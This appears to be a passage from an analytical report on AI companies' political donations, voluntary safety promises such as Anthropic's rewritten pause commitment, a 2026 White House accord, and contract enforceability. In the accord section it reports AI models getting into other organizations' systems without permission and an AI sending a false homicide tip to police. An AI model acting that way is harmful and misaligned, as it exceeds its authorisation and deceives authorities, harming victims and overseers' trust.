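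Leading the Future's network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its only spending in a competitive race supported Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million on that race, and Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Super PACs can achieve high win rates by spending in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines a claim by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. White concludes that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races was spent backing candidates who lost.

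*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links the results to anger over data centers. That may be part of the explanation, but Democrats won control of Congress, and in close races most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Some of them would probably have lost even without the AI industry's backing.

A donation to a candidate who is certain to win barely affects who makes the law. It may still earn the winner's gratitude, or at least some access, so it shows that the donor wants friends in Congress but not which bills the donor wants passed. Money spent in a contested primary reveals more about the donor's policy goals because the donor is trying to get one candidate's views into Congress instead of another's.

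### When an executive's gift counts as the company's

The super PAC Leading the Future said that Greg and Anna Brockman would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They paid the first half. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PAC said in February that the rest would arrive by the end of March, but it never did. In June Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public didn't find out until September 30, so for more than three months anyone who relied on the original announcement was counting $25 million that he did not plan to give.

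Brockman said he gave the money in a personal capacity. OpenAI wrote in June, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." An observer still has to decide whether to count the gift as OpenAI's position.

There is no evidence that OpenAI supplied the money, asked Brockman to give it or endorsed the group, any of which would clearly make the gift count. The gift is still evidence about the views of someone who helps run the company, and it deserves more weight the more power that person has. Brockman has a lot of power. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that in August he called the company's chief revenue officer to tell her that her time there was ending.

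The gift from OpenAI's president also fits the company's record, since OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and asked for federal preemption in 2025. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI's leaders want to block strict state laws, and that its president would have a 10% chance of making such a gift if they do and a 4% chance if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5, and the gift raises the observer's estimate from 50% to 71%. A gift from OpenAI's own account would have a much higher ratio.

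OpenAI gave up little by declaring its independence from Leading the Future. The declaration would be more convincing if the company had publicly backed a bill or candidate that the group opposed. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but he was criticizing the results of the spending rather than the group's aims.

The gift is better evidence of what Brockman himself wanted in 2025. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's valuation is close to $1 trillion. For someone who owned 1% of the company, $25 million would be 0.25% of that stake, so the expense alone proves little. But few people would pay to weaken rules they secretly wanted, and giving to this group made Brockman less popular with his staff. Since the public approves of safety campaigns, a company or executive might fund one as a bluff,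 but would have much less reason to fake opposition to safety rules.

The gift doesn't show whether Brockman thought lighter rules would be good for the world or good for OpenAI, since either motive would have led him to give. He may have wanted access to the government as well. In 2025 the couple also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc.

Brockman can argue that funding a group that wants one national set of rules is compatible with the "sufficient safeguards" he and Altman called for in November. He had also said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. A $25 million gift to a campaign for a law requiring those safeguards would be much better evidence that he wants them.

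Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's super PAC network. If Brockman's gift counts partly toward OpenAI's record, Amodei's counts at least as much toward Anthropic's, because he is the company's chief executive and his politics closely match its stated position.

### Anthropic's restricted gifts

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

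NBC News described Brockman and Anthropic as "pouring millions of dollars into rival super PACs". This was inexact, since Anthropic gave to a nonprofit that funds super PACs. It was also misleading about what the money could pay for if the restriction was part of the February gift, as the July announcement says it was. Anthropic could remove any doubt by publishing the gift agreement. The Campaign Legal Center also names Anthropic among donors who gave over $180 million in "an open effort to elect candidates", a description that does not reflect the restriction.

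A restricted gift can still increase election spending indirectly. Suppose a group's other donors give it $30 million, of which it plans to spend $10 million on public education and $20 million on elections. A company then gives it $40 million for education only. The group can use the company's money for the education work it had already planned and move its own $10 million to elections. Its election spending rises from $20 million to $30 million, although it never spends a dollar of the company's gift on a candidate. In general,

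money freed = min(*R*, *E*),

where *R* is the restricted gift and *E* is the unrestricted money that the group would otherwise have spent on the same purpose. If it had planned to spend everything on elections, *E* would be zero and the gift would free nothing.

Under tax law, gifts restricted to non-election work can still let a group spend more on elections. Election work can't be the primary activity of a 501(c)(4) group, which lawyers commonly take to mean that it must be less than half of the group's spending. Public First Action gave $24.3 million to its super PACs, so by that rule it needs to spend more than $24.3 million on other work. Anthropic's $40 million is enough to meet that requirement by itself. The gifts may therefore have allowed election spending that would otherwise have been illegal for the group.

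The restriction still matters. If Public First Action obeyed it, the entire $24.3 million came from other donors, and the group couldn't have moved Anthropic's money into the Bores race when it needed more. A fair record would list $40 million for issue campaigns and note that an unknown amount helped candidates indirectly. The group's annual tax returns will eventually show how it divided its spending, but the public versions can omit donors' names.

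The gifts are weak evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because an insincere company of its size could easily afford them. Anthropic is worth nearly $1 trillion, so $40 million is about 0.004% of its value. At the quarterly revenue of $17 billion used earlier to estimate a 3% tax, it takes in that much in a little over five hours.

Such a company would also have to count the political effect, as with the hypothetical $20 million gift. Suppose a strict testing law would reduce its value by 1%, or $10 billion, and the gifts raise the law's chance of passing by 1 percentage point. The expected loss is $100 million, which brings the total cost to $140 million. The company would still give if a reputation for caring about safety were worth more than that, which it might be if the company relies partly on that reputation to recruit researchers and sell to hospitals and banks.

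The causes Anthropic gave to make its support for regulation more credible. Its July announcement backed the rules it had proposed in June, which include civil penalties and would apply to its own products. The gifts also put the company at odds with investors and officials it might prefer not to annoy. But the gifts were highly visible, pleased Anthropic's staff and may help pass rules that burden its rivals more.

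Anthropic's donations to Public First Action are moderate evidence that it wants some regulation, and weaker evidence of how strict it wants the rules to be. The draft bill Anthropic circulated in October would have made it quite difficult to block a model. An observer could learn more by checking whether Public First Action ever criticizes Anthropic's proposals, and whether Anthropic keeps donating if it does.

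### Pressure from employees

OpenAI's staff appear to have changed what Brockman did with his money. Some criticized his gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post for employees on June 1. Later that month, ten days after OpenAI published its statement on outside political groups, Brockman sent the Slack message about his donations. He wrote that he felt terrible about how much the super PAC had distracted people at the company.

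Brockman's explanation suggests that he stopped because of the trouble the gift was causing at work, not because he had changed his mind about regulation. The Guardrails Alliance also credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it was raising money for the other side and had reason to claim a victory.

Employees have this influence because skilled AI researchers are hard to replace and can easily find work at a rival. They can impose a reputational penalty that companies often escape when they break promises to the public. But they can influence only people who depend on them. OpenAI's researchers had no such influence over Andreessen and Horowitz, who supplied about two-thirds of the money that Leading the Future had received by March.

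Some OpenAI employees also promised the Guardrails Alliance over $200,000 of their own money in July. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave, but it may be a bigger sacrifice for them. They have less money, they risked annoying their bosses, and strict rules could reduce the value of any OpenAI shares they own. The pledge is good evidence of what those employees believe, though not of what most of their colleagues believe.

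Employees can act as a check only if they feel safe disagreeing. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

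No evidence links the firings to the super PAC, but other employees may now think that objecting is riskier. If OpenAI's staff complain less about the next political donation, an outsider won't be able to tell whether they approve of it or fear for their jobs.

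## Whether earlier voluntary promises were kept

Most AI companies that now ask for laws have already made voluntary promises about safety, and whether they kept them is evidence about their reliability. Legislatures publish records of bills and election regulators publish records of donations, but no official body tracks voluntary promises, so observers have to do it themselves.

### How to score a promise

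For each promise, the observer records the exact wording, the deadline or triggering event, the evidence of what the company did, and the outcome. The observer should also save a dated copy of the wording, because companies revise their policies. For example, five versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic posts the earlier versions with the changes marked, so outsiders can compare them.

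Most promises whose time has come have one of four outcomes:

- Kept: the company did what the words required, on time, and outsiders can confirm it.
- Broken: the deadline passed or the triggering event happened, and the company didn't do it.
- Rewritten before it applied: the company weakened or withdrew the promise before the event that would have triggered it.
- Unverifiable: the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

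The third outcome, rewriting a promise early, needs its own category. "Broken" is too harsh, because the company never violated the promise while it was in force. But counting the promise as "kept" would reward companies for withdrawing promises just before they have to act on them.

Some promises can't be verified. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can't observe what Anthropic's leaders believe, so they could never show that the company had broken this promise.

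The result also depends on how an observer counts. Suppose a company made 20 promises. It kept 8, broke 2 and rewrote 4, and the other 6 can't be verified. The company could say that it kept 80% of the promises that came due and can be checked. A critic could say that it demonstrably kept only 40% of all its promises. If it actually kept all 6 of the unverifiable ones, the true figure would be 70%. A fair scorer would report the range from 40% to 70%, along with the number of rewritten promises.

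### Studies of many companies at once

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more companies joined later, though xAI did not. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

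The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73% and Meta 67%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The order at the top means little, because OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators and Anthropic 24, and the two researchers at first disagreed on one item in four.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, or there may be no way to verify it. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Other companies may have shared information privately. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft. Eleven scored zero, though some may have withheld evidence for security reasons. The paper gives the average score on this commitment as 17% in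 one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is consistent with the individual scores it describes.

Some scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no such products. All 16 got credit for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the first group may have been following these practices anyway.

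At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more demanding promise to publish safety frameworks that set limits on acceptable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Twenty companies eventually signed. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

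A company can also fulfill the Seoul promise to publish a framework with a document that it could hardly ever violate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which may be natural in such a young field. The paper also found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to tell whether companies had kept them.

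One remedy is to pay an outsider to check whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission them.

### Promises by single companies

| Promise | Deadline or trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of the computing power it had secured goes to superalignment | July 2027 | Unverifiable, but probably not on course |
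| OpenAI, 2023: no release of high-risk models without strong safeguards | A model reaches the risk level | Loosened before it applied |
| Google, 2023: safety reports for major public releases | No deadline | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| xAI, February 2025: a revised safety framework within three months | May 2025 | Broken; published in August |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | Safeguards fall behind | Rewritten before it applied |
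| Anthropic, February 2026: find more flaws in its safeguards than paid outsiders do | January 1, 2027 | Kept early, by its own assessment |

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over four years. That covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, though people often remember it as 20% of the company's total. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, the promised amount would have fallen to 2.5% of the total by the fourth year.

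Even so, OpenAI seems to have fallen short. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was integrating the work into its wider research. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. The four years end in July 2027, and safety research elsewhere in the company might count toward the total, so OpenAI could still claim to have kept the promise. Publishing how much computing power it has used for this work could settle the question.

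OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for severe risks. In April 2025 it added that it might lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, because such a release could change the overall level of risk. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In July 2025 it treated a product as high-risk in biology for the first time.

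In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on its significant new public models, covering matters such as safety tests and limitations. In March 2025, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without one. Google said the release was experimental and that the report would come when the model was generally available. It published a short report about three weeks after the release and more detail later. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The White House promise had no deadline, so the delay was not a clear breach, but the public could already use the model while Google called it experimental. OpenAI made a similar argument in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said the model was not at the frontier.

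xAI's case is simpler because its promise had a date. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would produce a revised version within three months. The revision appeared in August, about three months late, and xAI does not appear to have explained why.

Meta has changed its position on releasing model weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was committed to open-source AI. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. This weakened Meta's commitment to openness, but many safety researchers would accept his reason. Counting every revision as a failure would penalize companies for changing their policies when they learn something new.

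### How Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, linked levels of capability to required safeguards. Its most important consequence, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic replaced this commitment on February 24, 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. It also adopted some commitments that apply only when it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

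Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the accompanying announcement:

- The capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous.
- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. A study by the research organization RAND had described the strictest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

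Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the world might become less safe. In a statement to Business Insider, it cited "heightened competition", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

The first two reasons rest partly on things Anthropic learned after 2023. The argument from competition is weaker, because Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the promise. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, so withdrawing it because of competition removes it just when it would have been useful. In Anthropic's defense, since October 2024 the policy had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without those safeguards. Anthropic also announced the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling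 Policy v3* that many close observers nevertheless consider the commitment broken.

Anthropic had made a smaller change of this kind before. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed its security standard, which no longer covered model theft by some of the most capable insiders. Eight days later, it released the first model held to that standard. The short gap suggests that Anthropic changed the standard because it wasn't ready to meet the old one, although the new wording may also have been more realistic.

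The 2026 policy introduced a public roadmap of dated goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One goal was to develop an internal method that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people to report flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. This is evidence that Anthropic followed through, but the company set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

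### After Anthropic said it had met its threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the current wording, Anthropic meets it if it observes AI helping to double the pace of progress, or expects AI to do so. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The first version of the filing, two weeks earlier, had warned only that Anthropic might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

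The date is open to dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said the company might already have crossed the threshold by July 15. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't properly check the November decision because Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models, saying that some of the information could help competitors.

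Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to pause. The policy calls for ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and public reports that outsiders review. Until February 2026, the policy linked a similar threshold to security strong enough to stop governments from stealing the model. Under that version, Anthropic might have had to prove it had that security or stop, so the change had practical consequences within nine months.

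Anthropic then took steps that the policy didn't require. On November 30 Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the delay moved the first stage of training from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic could extend the delay if safety and security work hadn't progressed enough by January. Amodei also said the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These transfers are easier to verify than the delay, because employees and the outside evaluators can see who has moved.

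Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% after the announcement. If investors had expected the delay to be expensive, the price should have fallen, so the rise is evidence against treating the delay as a costly signal. But the essay contained other news, and rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise.

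Critics had reason to want more than Amodei's call for slower progress. Less than two months after he first made it, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Much of that speed came from work done before his September essay, so the fairer test is whether the pace falls in 2027.

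### Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use

Anthropic kept to another position despite a serious threat from the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms didn't allow the military to use Claude, its AI model, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. Amodei refused on February 26, two days after Anthropic's weaker scaling policy took effect. He said that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

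Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *The Next Web* reported that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. These rulings concern what the government may do, so they don't show whether Anthropic was sincere.

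The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic cares about these two limits. It knew of the threat when it refused, and the possible loss was much larger than the contract, because a designation can drive away other customers who work for the military. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, though it had an interest in making the harm look large. After losing the appeal in September, it asked for another hearing rather than giving in.

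Anthropic also benefited from the refusal. Within days, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The refusal probably helped with hiring too. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. But Anthropic couldn't have been sure in February that these benefits would outweigh the harm from the designation, so the benefits weaken the evidence without removing it.

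Other companies had already relaxed their military limits. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, saying it wanted clearer rules that allowed some national security work. In November 2024 Meta let US defense agencies use its Llama models. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should cooperate on national security. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement shortly after Anthropic's refusal and said it included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon honors those limits, OpenAI may have protected much the same principles as Anthropic while giving up far less.

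### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement on the safety of frontier models. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and chief executive Sundar Pichai for Google. Microsoft did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general.

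The accord has four commitments. It originally gave no dates for them, but the companies agreed on some dates when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. The dates in the table come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Commitment | Date | Evidence that a company kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' abilities and behavior during training and use | Plan by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | The plan and the standards |
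| An internal team that checks the controls | December 31, 2026 | The team's leader, size and powers |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing an audit | The auditor's name, access and findings |
| An independent board committee that oversees the work | "Will aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 | The committee's members and the date of the meeting |

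The controls must cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and must stop models from hacking into systems. Mascellino connects the hacking provision to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own incidents.

Trump told reporters that the voluntary accord on AI standards was morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements and contains no penalties. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes their statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump said the companies would be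 "policing each other". Competitors have a motive to expose each other's failures, but the accord doesn't give them access to each other's models or audits.

Twelve days earlier, Karpf (2026) had asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, given that Anthropic was then winning the race it proposed to slow. The accord also retains one of the main weaknesses of the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish evidence of what they did to keep their promises. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The companies wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in their technology, but they didn't promise to publish the results.

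The December dates are an improvement because outsiders can soon check some of them. The wording is still loose in places. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January, so a company that tries and fails would still have kept that promise. The promise to hire an auditor is firmer, but a company could keep it by signing a contract on December 31 and then giving the auditor very little access.

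The government can pressure the companies. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House told AI companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional". The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also shows that an administration can hurt a company that displeases it. But this threat doesn't reliably make companies keep their promises, because an administration might ignore a friendly company's breach or punish an unfriendly company that had kept its word.

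Companies have also begun to make voluntary promises about sharing their wealth, and VandeHei and Allen describe three. Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, a stake that would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Outsiders will be able to look for the transfer in its securities filings. Musk promised to give every American child a share of SpaceX in 2027, at a cost of about $10.5 billion, but gave no details of how this would work. Altman suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, which is still only a proposal and would probably need approval from Congress.

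### What a past record predicts

Keeping a cheap promise is weak evidence that a company will keep an expensive one. Suppose each company keeps a promise only when doing so costs less than some limit, and an observer thinks a company's limit is equally likely to be $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion. If the company keeps ten promises that cost it $5 million each, all three limits remain equally likely, so the chance that it would keep a $200 million promise is still one in three. If it instead keeps a single promise that costs $150 million, the observer can rule out the two lower limits and expect it to keep the $200 million promise as well.

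How much a company will sacrifice to keep a promise depends on the promise. In the same week of February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and accepted a severe penalty to keep its limits on military use. These decisions can be consistent, because Anthropic thought the military uses it prohibited were wrong, but had come to think that pausing might do no good if other companies didn't pause too. An observer trying to predict whether Anthropic would delay a valuable model should therefore give more weight to its decision about pausing than to its decision about the Pentagon.

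A company's record is less useful when its leaders change. The two people who led OpenAI's superalignment team left within a year of the promise, and the remaining executives controlled the computing power. Suppose an observer thinks a company has a 90% chance of keeping a promise if the same people stay in charge and a 50% chance if they leave. If there is a 40% chance that they will leave before the promise comes due, the overall chance that the company will keep it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. But stable leadership doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its promises. Pichai ran Google when it made its 2018 weapons pledge and when it dropped the pledge, and Amodei ran Anthropic throughout the history of its pause commitment.

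A change of owner can also make it unclear which company is bound by a promise. xAI signed the Seoul commitments before it became part of SpaceX. Musk signed the September accord for xAI, but the White House listed SpaceX among the companies that agreed to the December dates. An observer should record which company is bound and ask any new owner to confirm the old promises in writing. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and OpenAI has restructured its nonprofit's control, so their earlier records may also be less reliable guides to their future conduct than they were.

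The accord's first deadlines will be a weak test for all six companies, because hiring an auditor costs them very little. A better test will come if an auditor finds a serious fault in a model that is ready for release and a competitor is about to release its own.

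## Contracts, escrow and legal liability for broken promises

If an outside auditor finds a serious fault in a model just before its release, the September accord does not stop the company from releasing it anyway. The company would risk only its reputation and perhaps the White House's anger. A contract could add a penalty that the company agrees to in advance and that someone else can enforce.

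### What makes a pledge enforceable

US courts don't enforce a promise just because a company made it in public. The table compares a typical safety pledge with a version that could work as a contract.

| Requirement | Typical pledge | Enforceable version |
|---|---|---|
| Definite terms | "We will pause if our safeguards fall behind" | No release of any model that fails a named test run by a named evaluator |
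| Consideration, meaning something given in exchange | None | A customer pays for a service and gets the promise as part of the deal |
| Somebody entitled to sue | Nobody | The customer, or a trust that the contract names |
| A remedy | Bad publicity | A fixed payment, or a court order against the release |
| Limits on amendment | The company can rewrite it | No change before 2030 unless the trust agrees |

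A contract can be valid without the last feature, but then the parties can cancel it whenever they both want to. Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment probably had no legal force, although Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes it as the one that "actually bound the company". Anthropic made the commitment to nobody in particular, got nothing specific in exchange and could rewrite it, as it did in February 2026.

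A company's promise to make a gift usually lacks consideration, but a court may still enforce it if the company should have expected somebody to rely on it, and that person did so and lost money. Some states also enforce pledges to charities fairly readily, because charities plan their spending around them. Anthropic's pledge of 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund should therefore be easier to enforce than a general promise to develop AI responsibly, once the fund exists and has accepted the pledge.

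Members of the public can rarely sue over a contract they didn't sign, even one meant to help them. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), several companies had taken federal money and promised to hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. Residents sued, saying the companies hadn't provided the jobs. California's Supreme Court ruled that the residents had no right to enforce a promise the companies had made to the government.

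The remedy can also be too small. Suppose a hospital chain buys an AI service on condition that the developer never releases a model that has failed a safety test. If the developer breaks the condition, the chain can recover only its own losses, which may be nothing even if the release endangers millions of people. The contract could set a larger payment in advance, but US courts refuse to enforce a payment that is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. The chain could instead ask a judge to stop the release if it learned of the failed test in time, but for an open-weight model, a court order that came one day after the release would be nearly useless.

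A contract helps enforce a company's promise only if the party with the right to sue wants the promise kept. Anthropic sold Claude to the Pentagon with limits on military use, but the Pentagon wanted to remove them.

### The clause that OpenAI and Microsoft removed

For almost seven years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included special terms for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft could use OpenAI's earlier technology but would have no commercial rights to AGI. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI as saying that its nonprofit's board would decide when it had reached AGI. The public stood to benefit because a nonprofit with a mission to help humanity would control the most powerful systems, and its largest investor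 would have no claim to them.

The table shows the later versions of the clause, based on *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) and the companies' announcements.

| Date | How to tell that OpenAI had reached AGI | What Microsoft would then lose |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board decides | Rights to AGI |
| 2023 agreement, reported in 2024 | Systems can earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | Rights to AGI |
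| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusive rights, its share of revenue and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

The October 2025 terms let Microsoft keep using OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI (OpenAI, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly said that nothing about that day's announcements changed their terms. Two months later, OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone, but the October terms had already removed most of the clause's public benefit.

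Neither company broke its word, because they were the only parties to the contract and could change it whenever they both wanted to. Suppose the clause was worth $2 billion to OpenAI as leverage, cost Microsoft $6 billion in expected profit and gave the public a benefit worth $10 billion. Microsoft could pay OpenAI $4 billion to drop it. Each company would be $2 billion better off, but the public would lose its $10 billion benefit and have no say in the decision.

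The clause was a flawed safeguard in any case. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early, and OpenAI had a financial motive to do so. The $100 billion test measured earning power, so it would have missed a dangerous system that made little money. The expert panel was a sensible answer to Microsoft's worry, but the April announcement offered the public no other protection that depended on how capable OpenAI's models became.

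To protect the public, a contract has to give a veto over amendments to somebody who cares about the promise and can't profit from giving it up. That could be a state attorney general or an independent trust.

### Deposits a company can lose

A company can also put money beyond its own reach. With an escrow deposit, this works in four steps:

1. The company gives the money to an escrow agent, usually a bank, under an agreement that it can't cancel alone.
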